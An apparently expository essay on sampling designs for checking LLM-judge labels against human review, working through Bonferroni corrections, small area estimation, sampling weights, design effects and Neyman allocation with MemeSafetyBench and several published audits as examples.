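Suppose gpt-4o-mini's true agreement rate were 93.1% on every MemeSafetyBench task, the same as its overall score. With 13 reviews per task, about 12 of the 30 tasks would show perfect agreement, and there would be roughly an 82% chance that at least one task scored 10 out of 13 or worse. A table of results by task would make the judge look flawless on some tasks and unreliable on others, even though it was equally good at all of them.

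The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. With 30 intervals, each needs 99.83% confidence, and *Z* rises from 1.96 to about 3.14. The margin with 13 reviews grows from 27 points to 44, and the Wilson lower limit for a perfect score falls from 77% to 57%. Keeping the original margins would take about 2.6 times as many reviews. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a factor of 2.11 for 40 comparisons between models. That factor is lower because it applies to the sample needed to detect a difference, while the 2.6 applies to the width of an interval.

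The correction also makes real weaknesses harder to find. In a one-sided test for tasks where the judge's accuracy is below 93.1%, the judge has to get 8 or fewer of a task's 13 items right for the result to be significant. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% on a task would score that low about one time in ten.

The Holm correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm applies Bonferroni's threshold to the result with the smallest p-value and looser thresholds to the rest. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends Benjamini-Hochberg for picking out a subset from many tests.

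*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compares such methods in a search for combinations of personal attributes that change a language model's answers. In datasets with planted effects, Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of its flags were wrong. For a safety review, that can be a good trade if a flag only leads to a review of more items in the category, but it is a poor one if the flagged categories go straight into a published list of weaknesses.

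Reporting only the worst category doesn't avoid the problem, because the reviewer still had to compare all 30 to find it.

### Borrowing strength from other categories

Government statisticians face a similar problem when a national survey has only a few respondents in some districts. Their solution, small area estimation, combines each district's own result with information from the others. In its simplest form, the estimate for a category is

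γ × (the category's own rate) + (1 − γ) × (the rate predicted from all categories)

with γ = σ² / (σ² + *d*). Here σ² is the variance of the true category rates around the prediction, and *d* is the sampling variance of the category's own rate. A category with few reviews has a large *d* and therefore relies mostly on the prediction.

Suppose the judge's true agreement rates vary around 93% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 13 reviews, *d* is about 0.005 and σ² is 0.0025, so γ is one third. A task that scored 10 out of 13, or 77%, would get an estimate of 88%. If the assumptions hold, the typical error across tasks falls from about 7 points to 4.

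However, the method biases the estimates for unusual categories. If the judge were right on only 77% of that task's items, the estimates from repeated samples would still average about 88%. Pulling the estimates for unusual categories towards the rest improves the estimates overall, but in a safety review the unusual categories are often the ones people are looking for.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a version of this method on the accuracy of four language models. They drew small samples from large question sets, estimated accuracy by topic, and compared the estimates with the results on the full sets. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had about 30% lower squared error on average than each topic's own rate, and their intervals were about 20% narrower. Most of the intervals contained the true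 rate at least 90% of the time, slightly short of the intended 95%. On one group of text-generation tasks, each topic's own rate was more accurate than the combined estimate.

The benefit depends on how good the prediction is. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, sampled 932 of 9,324 benchmark questions, about 27 for each of 34 task types. Estimates based only on each task type's own results had a typical error of 8.2 points. Pulling every estimate towards a common average barely reduced this error. It fell to 5.9 points when they added the questions' difficulty for earlier models and shared more information between related task types.

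MemeSafetyBench suits this method because its harmful tasks belong to ten broader categories. The estimate for each of the five private-information tasks could borrow data mainly from the other four instead of from toxic comments. However, Kawano and colleagues warn that the method's assumptions matter most in the smallest groups, where estimates borrow the most from other groups and there is the least data to reveal a bad prediction.

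## How accurate is the overall figure from an equally split sample?

A dataset with categories has two overall rates. The whole-dataset rate counts every item once, so large categories count for more. The equal-category average is the plain average of the category rates, so every category counts the same. If *H* is the number of categories, *p*ₕ the true rate in category *h*, *W*ₕ that category's share of the items, and Σ means adding up over all categories, then

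whole-dataset rate = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ

equal-category average = (1/*H*) Σ *p*ₕ

For an LLM judge, the whole-dataset rate is the share of all its labels that a human would agree with, so it's the figure to use for estimating how many of 50,430 labels are wrong. The equal-category average describes how well the judge does on a typical task. The two figures differ when the judge's accuracy differs between large and small categories.

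The plain mean of an equally split sample estimates the equal-category average. With 13 reviews in each of 30 tasks, dividing all the matches by 390 gives the same number as averaging the 30 task rates, so gpt-4o-mini's reported agreement of 0.931 is an estimate of the average across tasks. Its variance is

(1/30²) × Σ *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/13

If *p* = 0.5 in every task, the variance is 0.25/390, the same as for a simple random sample of 390, and the margin of error is 5.0 points. The finite population correction for the smallest tasks reduces the margin to about 4.5 points. The planned 5-point margin therefore roughly holds, but it applies to the equal-category average.

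### Does an equal split reduce bias?

An estimate is biased if its average over many repeated samples differs from the true value. A simple random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the whole-dataset rate however unequal the tasks are, because a task with 28% of the items supplies 28% of the reviews on average. Sampling equally by task makes that estimate biased unless the results are reweighted by task size. Lee and colleagues write that equal sampling mitigated potential biases from the unequal task sizes, but for the whole-dataset rate there was no such bias to mitigate.

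Suppose the judge agrees with humans on 85% of the items in the two largest MemeSafetyBench tasks and on 97% everywhere else. (These rates are invented.) The two largest tasks are 2 of 30 tasks but hold 54.8% of the items, so

equal-category average = (2 × 85% + 28 × 97%)/30 = 96.2%

whole-dataset rate = 0.548 × 85% + 0.452 × 97% = 90.4%

The table compares three ways of estimating the whole-dataset rate from 390 reviews in this case.

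| Method | Average result over repeated samples | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, plain mean | 96.2% | 1.9 points |
| Equal split, weighted by task size | 90.4% | 7.6 points |
| Simple random sample, plain mean | 90.4% | 2.9 points |

The plain mean of the equally split sample, 96.2%, has the narrowest margin of error but overstates the judge's accuracy on the whole dataset by nearly 6 points. It implies that the judge mislabelled about 1,900 responses, when the actual number was over 4,800. Reviewing more responses with the same equal split would narrow the interval around 96.2% without correcting this error.

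The claim about bias is correct if the target is the equal-category average. With the same invented rates, the plain mean of a simple random sample would fall 5.8 points short of that target. Reweighting wouldn't fully correct the shortfall, because a random sample of this size would leave eight or nine tasks with no reviews. The equal split covers every task and gives a good estimate of the average across tasks.

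The actual figure of 0.931 is compatible with very different whole-dataset rates. It corresponds to 27 mismatches in 390 reviews, only 26 of which came from the two largest tasks. If the other tasks all had the same rate, the estimated whole-dataset rate would be 96.6% with none of the mismatches in the two largest tasks, and 86.7% with five of them there.

### Weighting the reviews

The correction weights each review by the number of items it represents. This sampling weight is the size of the category divided by the number of reviews in it. The estimated rate for the whole dataset is the sum of the weights of the reviewed items that match, divided by the sum of all the weights. This equals Σ *W*ₕ*p̂*ₕ, where *W*ₕ is category *h*'s share of the dataset and *p̂*ₕ is the sample rate in that category.

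Junker's Carnegie Mellon course notes, *Stratified Sampling Examples* (2012), give a short proof that this estimate is unbiased. Each category's sample is a simple random sample, so on average its rate equals the category's true rate. Multiplying each sample rate by its category's share and adding the results therefore gives the true overall rate on average. The proof holds for any number of reviews per category, as long as every category has at least one.

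In MemeSafetyBench, the weights run from about 1.2 to about 1,074.

| Task | Items | Sampling weight | Effect of one mismatch on the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 13,961 | 1,074 | 2.1 points |
| Stories with social stereotypes | 3,600 | 277 | 0.5 points |
| Emotionally manipulative messages | 412 | 32 | 0.06 points |
| Scam emails | 53 | 4.1 | 0.008 points |
| Social engineering guides | 15 | 1.2 | 0.002 points |

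Each mismatch lowers the unweighted mean by 0.26 points regardless of category, but a single mismatch on a toxic comment lowers the weighted mean more than 900 mismatches on social engineering guides would.

Junker calls a sample self-weighting when the plain mean and the weighted mean agree. Sampling in proportion to size guarantees this, because every item then has the same weight. He points out that people with no statistical training can then take the plain average and get the right number. In an equally split sample, the plain mean isn't guaranteed to match the weighted mean unless the categories are the same size.

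### Design effect and effective sample size

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. If we ignore the finite population correction, the variance of the weighted estimate is

Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ

where *n*ₕ is the number of reviews in category *h*. The shares are squared, so a category with a large share and few reviews contributes a great deal.

The design effect is this variance divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same total size. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, gives the example of a country with two regions, which have 80% and 20% of the population, and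 a survey that takes 1,000 people from each. The design effect for the national figure is 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews are as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,471 people.

For MemeSafetyBench, let *p* be 0.5 in every task. The variance of the weighted estimate is then (0.25/13) × Σ *W*ₕ², and a simple random sample of 390 has a variance of 0.25/390. Dividing one by the other gives

design effect = 30 × Σ *W*ₕ²

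The squares of the 30 task sizes add up to 422,968,206. Dividing by 50,430² gives 0.1663 for Σ *W*ₕ², so

design effect = 30 × 0.1663 = 4.99

effective sample size = 390/4.99 = 78

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25/78) = 0.111

The 390 reviews estimate the whole-dataset rate about as precisely as a simple random sample of 78 would, so the margin of error is about 11 points instead of 5. The finite population correction hardly changes this, because the annotator reviewed only a tiny fraction of the large tasks. The two largest tasks, with 26 reviews between them, account for 90% of the variance.

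For any equal split, the design effect is the number of categories times the sum of their squared shares of the dataset, if the outcome varies equally within each category. It is 1 when the categories are equal in size and approaches the number of categories when one contains nearly all the items. The formula uses only the category sizes, so you can calculate the design effect before review begins.

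An equal split would need 64 reviews per task to bring the whole-dataset margin down to 5 points. Eleven MemeSafetyBench tasks have fewer than 64 items, so the annotator would review those in full. The total would be 1,580 reviews, compared with 382 for a simple random sample.

Kalton and colleagues warn against applying the formula without checking its assumptions, especially the assumption that the outcome varies equally within every category. In the invented example, the judge is less reliable in the two largest tasks, so outcomes vary more there and the design effect is 6.8. If the two rates were swapped, to 97% in the largest tasks and 85% elsewhere, the design effect would be 2.5. The same 390 reviews can therefore have different design effects for different outcomes, such as task completion and refusals.

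When the categories are the same size, equal allocation doesn't make the overall figure less accurate, and it can be more accurate than a simple random sample. Junker imagines three urns of 100 balls each, in which 10%, 50% and 90% are yellow. Drawing 10 balls from each urn estimates the overall share of yellow balls with a margin of error of 13.6 points, compared with 17.3 for drawing 30 balls from the three urns combined. The margin is smaller because the number of balls from each urn is fixed, whereas in a simple random sample it varies by chance.

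### Small samples also affect the weighted margin

In practice, the variance has to be estimated from the sample rates, and the estimate is zero for any task where all 13 labels match. If the judge's true agreement rate is 93.1% on every task, there is about a 16% chance that both of the largest tasks score 13 out of 13. The calculation then omits those two tasks' share of the variance, which is 90% of the true total, and gives a margin of about 1.7 points instead of 5.6.

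One rough remedy is to assume that the rate is similar in every task and use the effective sample size of 78 in the Wilson formula. For a weighted estimate of 93%, this gives an interval of about 85% to 97%.

At rates around 93%, the plain mean of the equal split has a smaller typical error than the weighted estimate as long as the two largest tasks differ from the others by less than about 5 points. Within that range, the bias from ignoring the weights adds less error than the extra variance from weighting. But the 26 reviews in those two tasks give their rate only to within about 10 points, so the sample can't show whether the difference is that small. Anyone who uses the plain mean as the whole-dataset rate is assuming that the judge does about equally well on large and small tasks, and should say so.

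### When is the whole-dataset rate worth wanting?

A review may not need the whole-dataset rate, because category sizes in a benchmark often reflect how its developers built it. In MemeSafetyBench, a meme classed as hate speech could yield three items (a forum post, a handbook and a toxic comment), while a meme about social stereotypes could yield only one. Hate speech has 30,020 items, or 60% of the dataset, but that share is very weak evidence of what people ask vision-language models to do.

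The strongest reason to estimate the overall agreement rate anyway is that the benchmark's results depend on it. Lee and colleagues define their task completion rate as an average over items and report it separately for harmful and harmless instructions. The two largest tasks make up 59% of the harmful items, so the judge's errors on those tasks affect the published completion rates far more than its errors on private information. Finding out how far judge errors could have distorted a published rate requires an agreement rate that weights the tasks the same way.

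The sample has 338 reviews of harmful items across 26 tasks. Their effective sample size is about 68, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points at *p* = 0.5, or 6 points if the judge is right about 93% of the time. Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, the model whose responses the annotator reviewed, completed between 9% and 18% of the harmful instructions, as judged by gpt-4o-mini. An error rate of 7%, plus or minus 6 points, could account for a large part of that completion rate if most of the errors went in the same direction.

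The whole-dataset rate also makes sense when the items are a random draw from real use, such as a day's conversations with a chatbot, because the category sizes then reflect how often each kind of request occurs. It suits someone who plans to correct the labels and needs to know how many are wrong, too.

A third option is to weight each category by the severity of the harm or by how often it occurs in the real world. If *a*ₕ is the weight for category *h* and the weights add up to 1, the estimate is Σ *a*ₕ*p̂*ₕ, and the design effect of an equal split is *H* × Σ *a*ₕ².

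For example, MemeSafetyBench has ten categories of harm plus a harmless group. Private information has five tasks and social stereotypes has one, so weighting every task equally counts private information five times as much. Giving each of the eleven groups the same weight, split equally among its tasks, would correct this. The design effect would be only 1.2, and the margin of error would rise from 5.0 to 5.4 points. If half of the relevant requests in usage logs involved fraud, the four fraud tasks could share half the weight and the other 26 tasks could share the rest. The design effect would then be 2.2 and the margin of error 7.3 points.

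An equal split is suitable when people haven't agreed on how to weight the tasks. Someone who cares about only one task depends entirely on that task's reviews, and an equal split makes the smallest number of reviews for any task as large as possible. If the developers publish each task's size and number of matches, readers can apply their own weights.

Severity weights are a value judgment, and a figure weighted by severity is an index, not a share of any actual set of items. Frequency weights need data on real use, which outside researchers rarely have. Neither kind of weighting makes the items within a category more realistic. If the 53 requests for scam emails don't resemble what scammers ask for, giving them half of the total weight makes the overall figure less informative about real use.

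### Weighting in published audits

Reweighting can change an agreement rate a lot, as figures from *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) show. MUSE is a platform for testing whether models that accept text, images, audio and video will give in to harmful requests over several turns. An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, rates each response on a five-level scale that includes full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. A random sample for human review would have consisted mostly of refusals, so the researchers sampled by the judge's label. The 140 responses they could compare included 50 that the judge had labelled as full compliance and 50 as partial compliance.

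The precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report imply that the judge and the human labels agreed on whether a response was full compliance in 117 of the 140 cases, or 84%. The researchers then weighted each group by how often the judge used that label across the whole evaluation, which gave a "population-adjusted" agreement of 98%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, rose only from 0.61 to 0.67. When they also counted partial compliance as a success for the attacker, kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and the adjusted agreement was 89%.

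The 98% is high because full compliance is rare and the judge seldom confuses it with a refusal. Human reviewers agreed with only 58% of the judge's full-compliance labels. Weighting doesn't change this figure because all of those responses belong to one group and have the same weight. The judge also caught 94% of the responses in the sample that humans considered full compliance, but that percentage depends on the weights. The two or so cases it missed came from groups with other labels, and each could represent many more responses in the full evaluation.

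Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, limited their claim instead. Their benchmark tests whether language models can find formulas that explain scientific data, and it relies on LLM judges for three kinds of label. For each kind, they drew 15 items from each of nine models, 135 in all, spread as evenly as possible over the judge's possible outputs. Five experts labelled every item. The judges matched the experts' combined label on 89% of items for whether a model had reproduced a known formula from memory, on 92% of the individual checks for scientific validity, and on 67% of items for a five-level score of how much of a hidden formula the model had recovered.

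Huang and colleagues correctly state that these figures describe reliability on the validation sample, not average agreement over the benchmark's raw output. This prevents the kind of misreading that is easy to make with the MemeSafetyBench figure. But readers still don't know how often the judges err across the benchmark, which evaluates fourteen models, five more than the validation covers. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the results support using the judges at scale, because the judges disagreed with the experts about as much as the experts disagreed with one another. That comparison is useful evidence, but it comes from the same deliberately balanced sample. Since the judges had labelled everything, the researchers could have added a reweighted estimate for the nine models without any more human review.

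In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) report the weights for an audit of 1,000 records. They used a language model to screen 19,405 records of research papers, 10,023 from one database and 9,382 from another, for studies of decision trees, a common type of prediction model. For the audit, they sampled each database in proportion to its size and weighted each record by the number of records in its database divided by the number audited from that database. After weighting, a human reviewer who couldn't see the model's labels agreed with 97% of its relevance decisions.

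All the weights in this audit are about 19.4, so the plain mean would have given almost the same answer. Because the split is proportional, Veskoukis and Kalles are also justified in using the simple-random-sampling formula for their margin of 3.02 points. The same formula would understate the whole-dataset margin by more than half if it were applied to an equal split of MemeSafetyBench.

Veskoukis and Kalles also used the audit to correct a later count. The model had identified 2,329 pairs of a data type and a privacy law that covers it. They multiplied this by 0.415, the combined estimated accuracy of five successive steps, and got about 967 pairs. They also applied this factor to their breakdowns by industry and year. That assumes the model was equally accurate in every industry and year, which even a carefully weighted overall rate can't establish.

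## When would a different split be better?

The best way to divide a fixed number of reviews depends on the figure you want to estimate. An equal split of MemeSafetyBench's 390 reviews estimates the average across tasks to within about 5 points, but the whole-dataset rate only to within about 11. A proportional split estimates the whole-dataset rate to within 5 points but leaves eleven tasks with no reviews. Some splits between these two come within a point of the best possible margin on both figures.

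### Finding the best split

Suppose category *h* has weight *a*ₕ in the overall figure, and the weights add up to 1. The variance of the estimate is

Σ *a*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ

where *n*ₕ is the number of reviews in the category and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation (the spread) of its outcomes. For a yes-or-no label, *S*ₕ is √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)).

One more review in category *h* lowers the variance by roughly *a*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ². If this gain were larger in one category than in another, moving a review there would make the estimate more precise. At the best split, no such move helps, so the gain has to be the same everywhere. That happens when *n*ₕ is proportional to *a*ₕ*S*ₕ:

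*n*ₕ = *n* × *a*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *a*ₕ*S*ₕ

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* using a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising a quantity under a constraint. The familiar designs are special cases of this result.

| Figure to estimate | Weight *a*ₕ | Best split | Best split if outcomes vary equally in every category |
|---|---|---|---|
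| Whole-dataset rate | share of items, *W*ₕ | proportional to *W*ₕ*S*ₕ (Neyman allocation) | *nW*ₕ (proportional allocation) |
| Equal-category average | 1/*H* | proportional to *S*ₕ | *n*/*H* (equal allocation) |

Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives the most reviews to categories that are both large and mixed. A category where the judge is nearly always right needs few reviews, because almost any sample from it gives the same answer.

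The best argument for the equal split is that it gives the smallest variance when the target is the equal-category average and outcomes vary equally in every category (second row of the table). *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, applies the rule for unequal spreads to individual test questions. Every question counts equally, and the model answers a question more often if its performance on that question varies more with the wording.

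The formula also works with weights based on severity or real-world frequency. If fraud should count for half of the overall figure, it should get about half of the reviews. For MemeSafetyBench, that would be 195 of the 390 reviews, enough to cover nearly all of the 207 fraud items.

The spread *S*ₕ differs much less between categories than size does. It is 0.50 when the judge is right half the time, 0.40 at 80%, 0.26 at 93% and 0.10 at 99%, while MemeSafetyBench's largest task has over 900 times as many items as its smallest. Most of the benefit for the whole-dataset rate therefore comes from allocating by size. In the earlier invented example, the judge is right on 85% of the items in the two largest tasks and on 97% elsewhere, and the equal split gives a margin of 7.6 points for the whole dataset. Proportional allocation gives those two tasks 214 reviews and reduces the margin to 2.9 points.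 Neyman allocation gives them 280 reviews and reduces it to 2.7 points.

Proportional allocation also helps when nobody knows the spreads. Choi and colleagues show that it gives the tightest guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rates are. For 390 reviews of MemeSafetyBench, the guaranteed 95% margin on the whole-dataset rate is 6.9 points under proportional allocation and 15.4 under the equal split. By the same algebra, the equal split gives the tightest guarantee for the equal-category average.

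These formulas rarely produce whole numbers. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that assigning reviews one at a time, each to the category where it lowers the variance most, gives the best whole-number split. The paper also shows that the finite population correction doesn't change which split is best, because it subtracts the same amount from the variance under every split. A category still can't receive more reviews than it has items.

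### When some items take longer to review

Reviewing a long manual takes more time than reviewing a one-line comment. If a review in category *h* costs *c*ₕ and the total budget is fixed, the gain that has to be equal across categories is the gain per unit of cost, *a*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/(*c*ₕ*n*ₕ²). The best split then becomes

*n*ₕ proportional to *a*ₕ*S*ₕ/√*c*ₕ

Morikawa and colleagues give this rule for estimating the whole-dataset rate. Suppose a manual takes four minutes to review, a toxic comment takes one, and the two tasks have the same weight and spread. The comments should then get twice as many reviews as the manuals, though the manuals would still take twice as much of the reviewer's time.

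Because of the square root, moderate differences in cost change the split only slightly. Costs matter more if one category needs a scarce specialist. If a review by a chemist costs nine times as much as an ordinary review, the chemist's category should get a third of the reviews it would otherwise receive.

### Designs between equal and proportional

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes the usual options as a range from equal allocation to proportional allocation to Neyman allocation. Survey designers also use compromises that take more items from large categories while still taking enough from small ones.

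Power allocation makes *n*ₕ proportional to *N*ₕ^*q*, where *N*ₕ is the number of items in the category and *q* is between 0 and 1. A *q* of 0 gives the equal split, and 1 gives proportional allocation. The most common choice in between is ½, called square-root allocation, which gives a category with 100 times as many items 10 times as many reviews.

Another approach guarantees *m* reviews in every category and shares out the rest proportionally:

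*n*ₕ = *m* + (*n* − *Hm*) × *W*ₕ

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a minimum like this in its allocation procedure for both proportional and spread-weighted splits. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which sets its quotas from a judge's scores, requires at least two labels per stratum, the fewest needed to estimate a spread.

A split can also minimise the sum of the variances of both overall figures. That sum is Σ (*W*ₕ² + 1/*H*²)*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ, so the same minimisation makes *n*ₕ proportional to *S*ₕ√(*W*ₕ² + 1/*H*²). In a small category, *W*ₕ is close to zero and the 1/*H*² term sets the number of reviews, so small categories get nearly the same number. In a very large category, *W*ₕ dominates and the number is nearly proportional to size.

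### Five ways to divide 390 reviews

The table compares these designs on MemeSafetyBench, with *p* = 0.5 in every task and no finite population correction. Estimates of the whole-dataset rate use sampling weights.

| Design | Reviews in the largest task | Reviews in each 15-item task | Margin, whole-dataset rate | Margin, equal-category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 108 | 0 | 5.0 points | no estimate |
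| Five per task, rest proportional | 71 | 5 | 5.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Smallest sum of the two variances | 65 | 8 | 5.9 points | 5.8 points |
| Square root | 52 | 2 | 6.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Equal | 13 | 13 | 11.1 points | 5.0 points |

Under proportional allocation, each of the eleven smallest tasks is due less than half a review, so ordinary rounding gives them none. Those tasks make up all of the fraud, private information and copyright categories, so reviewers would see nothing from three of the ten kinds of harm. Leaving them out barely affects the whole-dataset rate, because they hold only 0.7% of the items. If the judge were wrong about every one of those items, the rate would change by at most 0.7 points.

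Giving every task at least five reviews widens the whole-dataset margin by only 0.6 points compared with proportional allocation. This minimum uses 150 reviews, and the other 240 go mostly to the large tasks. The design effect formula gives about 1.3, compared with 5.0 for the equal split.

Five reviews are enough to notice a judge that fails badly on a task, but not to measure its accuracy there. For a task with 15 items, five reviews give a margin of error of about 37 points, compared with 10 points for the equal split's 13 reviews. If all five labels match, the Wilson lower limit on accuracy for similar requests is 57%, compared with 77% if all 13 match.

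Square-root allocation does worse than the five-review minimum on both overall figures. It gives MemeSafetyBench's many medium-sized tasks more reviews than are needed to estimate the whole-dataset rate, while the smallest tasks get only two each. Square-root allocation might do better on a dataset without such tiny categories.

The design that minimises the sum of the two variances is probably the best general-purpose choice of the five. Each overall margin is less than a point wider than the best possible one, and the smallest tasks still get 8 reviews. Lee and colleagues could have used it without collecting any more labels, but they would have had to weight the reviews for each figure, because under this design the plain mean of all 390 labels estimates neither the whole-dataset rate nor the equal-category average.

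### A minimum plus a proportional share in practice

*EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design to check automatic scores for office work. Its benchmark has 240 tasks, 60 each for presentations, documents, spreadsheets and jobs involving several file types. Six combinations of a language model and agent software produced 1,440 scored outputs, and the researchers chose 240 of them for human rating.

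They took 60 outputs from each kind of work, 15 from each of four difficulty tiers. Within each tier, they sorted the outputs into four bands by automatic score: exactly zero, up to 33, up to 67 and up to 100. They took at least two outputs from every band that contained any, and filled the remaining places in proportion to the size of the bands.

The equal split by difficulty lost almost no precision, because the tiers hold 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the tasks. If scores vary equally in every tier, the design effect of that step is 1.04. The minimum per band can distort the sample more, since it takes up 8 of the 15 places when all four bands contain outputs. But it ensured that raters saw outputs with a score of zero wherever there were any. Liu and colleagues kept those outputs in because they thought judge errors there mattered most.

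On a 100-point scale, the automatic scores differed from the human scores by an average of 3.8 points for spreadsheets and 9.6 points for presentations. Estimating the average error over all 1,440 outputs would require sampling weights, because the sample over-represents the rarer score bands.

### Experiments on equal and unequal splits

Researchers can compare splits by simulation if they already know every label. They hide the labels, draw many samples with each split, and measure how far the estimates are from the true figure.

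Choi and colleagues did this for the accuracy of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. They asked the model 8,000 of the questions and had it state how likely each of its answers was to be correct. They sorted the answers into five bands of stated confidence, each 20 points wide, and merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. They drew 5,000 samples for each combination of design and sample size. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.5%.

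| Split of 200 labels | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.56 points |
| Proportional | 2.46 points |
| Ideal Neyman | 2.41 points |

The ideal Neyman split, which uses the true spreads that a real audit wouldn't know, hardly improved on the proportional split. Equal allocation did much worse because most answers fell into one or two bands and the nearly empty bands used up labels. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the equal split would need about 3.4 times as many labels to match the proportional one.

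Even a simple random sample would have been more precise than the equal split, because sampling each group equally would lose more precision than grouping the answers could gain. The standard formula gives a typical error of 2.8 points for 200 answers chosen at random.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied a case where unequal spreads matter more. This EU law requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report both recall, the share of violating posts that the system catches, and precision, the share of its removals that are correct. Accuracy alone can look excellent when violations are rare. As an example, they applied a ten-keyword filter to about 1.7 million comments from the public dataset CivilComments. It classified nearly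 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

Calculating recall requires an estimate of how many toxic comments the filter missed. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic. Wei and colleagues asked how many labels it would take to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value, or about 0.8 percentage points. They trained a classifier on other comments, used its scores to divide the remaining comments into groups, and compared several ways of sampling from the groups.

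| Design | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,247 |
| Eight equal-sized groups, pilot of 50 labels each | about 940 |
| Eight ideal groups, ideal Neyman split | 353 |

In the pilot design, annotators first label 50 comments from each group to get a rough estimate of its spread, which then determines where the remaining labels go. This took less than half as many labels as random sampling. Pilot-based splits also did better than equal ones, though with too many groups the pilots used more labels than they saved. Because the groups were the same size, the equal split was also the proportional one, so the gain over it came entirely from differences in spread. Most groups contained hardly any toxic comments, so a few labels in each were enough, and annotators could concentrate on the groups where toxic and acceptable comments were mixed.

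The last row of the table is a lower bound for comparison, since choosing the groups and the split required knowing all the labels.

### The risk of guessing the spreads

A Neyman split based on bad estimates can do worse than no stratification. Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) found this in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, an early study of how to save on professional ratings of translations. They had complete sets of ratings and simulated rating only 5% to 50% of the segments (roughly, sentences). They grouped segments by document and estimated each document's spread from automatic quality scores.

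| Method | Average error, English to German | Average error, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| Proportional by document | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Neyman by document, estimated spreads | 0.213 | 0.356 |

These errors are on a scale from 0 to 25. Proportional allocation reduced the average error by 8% and 14%, while the supposedly optimal split increased it by about a quarter. The automatic scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings (below 0.5), so the split concentrated ratings in the wrong documents. Some documents could also receive no ratings. Smoothing the estimates didn't make the method better than proportional allocation. Saldías and colleagues did not test an equal split.

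Small pilots can mislead in a similar way. Suppose reviewers started with five items from each MemeSafetyBench task and the judge was right 93% of the time. In about 70% of tasks, all five labels would match. The estimated spread in those tasks would be zero, so Neyman's formula, taken literally, would assign them no further reviews. The chance of this happening in both of the largest tasks is nearly 50%.

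Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with 50,000, 30,000, 15,000, 4,000 and 1,000 items and error rates from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. With 100 to 2,000 labels, an equal split had a squared error 36% to 49% above that of the ideal Neyman split. A two-stage design that relied on the spreads from a small pilot had a squared error 4 to 38 times the ideal. The simulation didn't include a proportional split, but its squared error would be about 14% above the ideal according to the variance formula.

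For each new label, their method, TS-Neyman, randomly draws a plausible spread for every group, given the labels so far, and uses these draws to choose a group. Groups with few labels have uncertain spreads, so the method still picks them sometimes. It kept the squared error within about 15% of the ideal. It requires reviewers to label items one at a time, or in small batches, and to enter the results before the next items are chosen.

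A simpler protection is to add imaginary results to the pilot. Choi and colleagues add half a correct answer and half an incorrect one to each group. With a pilot of five, the estimated spread is then 0.28 for a task where all five match and 0.43 for a task where one doesn't. The task with the mismatch would get about one and a half times as many further reviews as the other, relative to its size, instead of all of them.

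Simply pooling a pilot with the later sample makes the judge look slightly too accurate on average. A category with a lucky, perfect pilot gets few further reviews, so its inflated score persists, while a category with an unlucky pilot gets more reviews, which dilute the bad luck. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by counting the pilot items as known and using only the second round to estimate the rest of the category. However, in a category with thousands of items, the pilot labels then barely affect the estimate.

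### Do these results apply to harm categories?

Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's confidence, and Wei and colleagues grouped comments by a classifier's score. Such groups separate likely errors from unlikely ones, which is why good allocation can save so many labels. None of these experiments used harm categories, and tasks such as fake news and scam emails may be poor predictors of where an LLM judge goes wrong. If the judge is about equally accurate on all of them, Neyman allocation gives about the same split as proportional allocation.

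The loss of precision from ignoring category size does carry over to MemeSafetyBench, because it follows from the variance formula. The equal split had a design effect of roughly 2.7 in Choi and colleagues' simulation, compared with about 5 for MemeSafetyBench.

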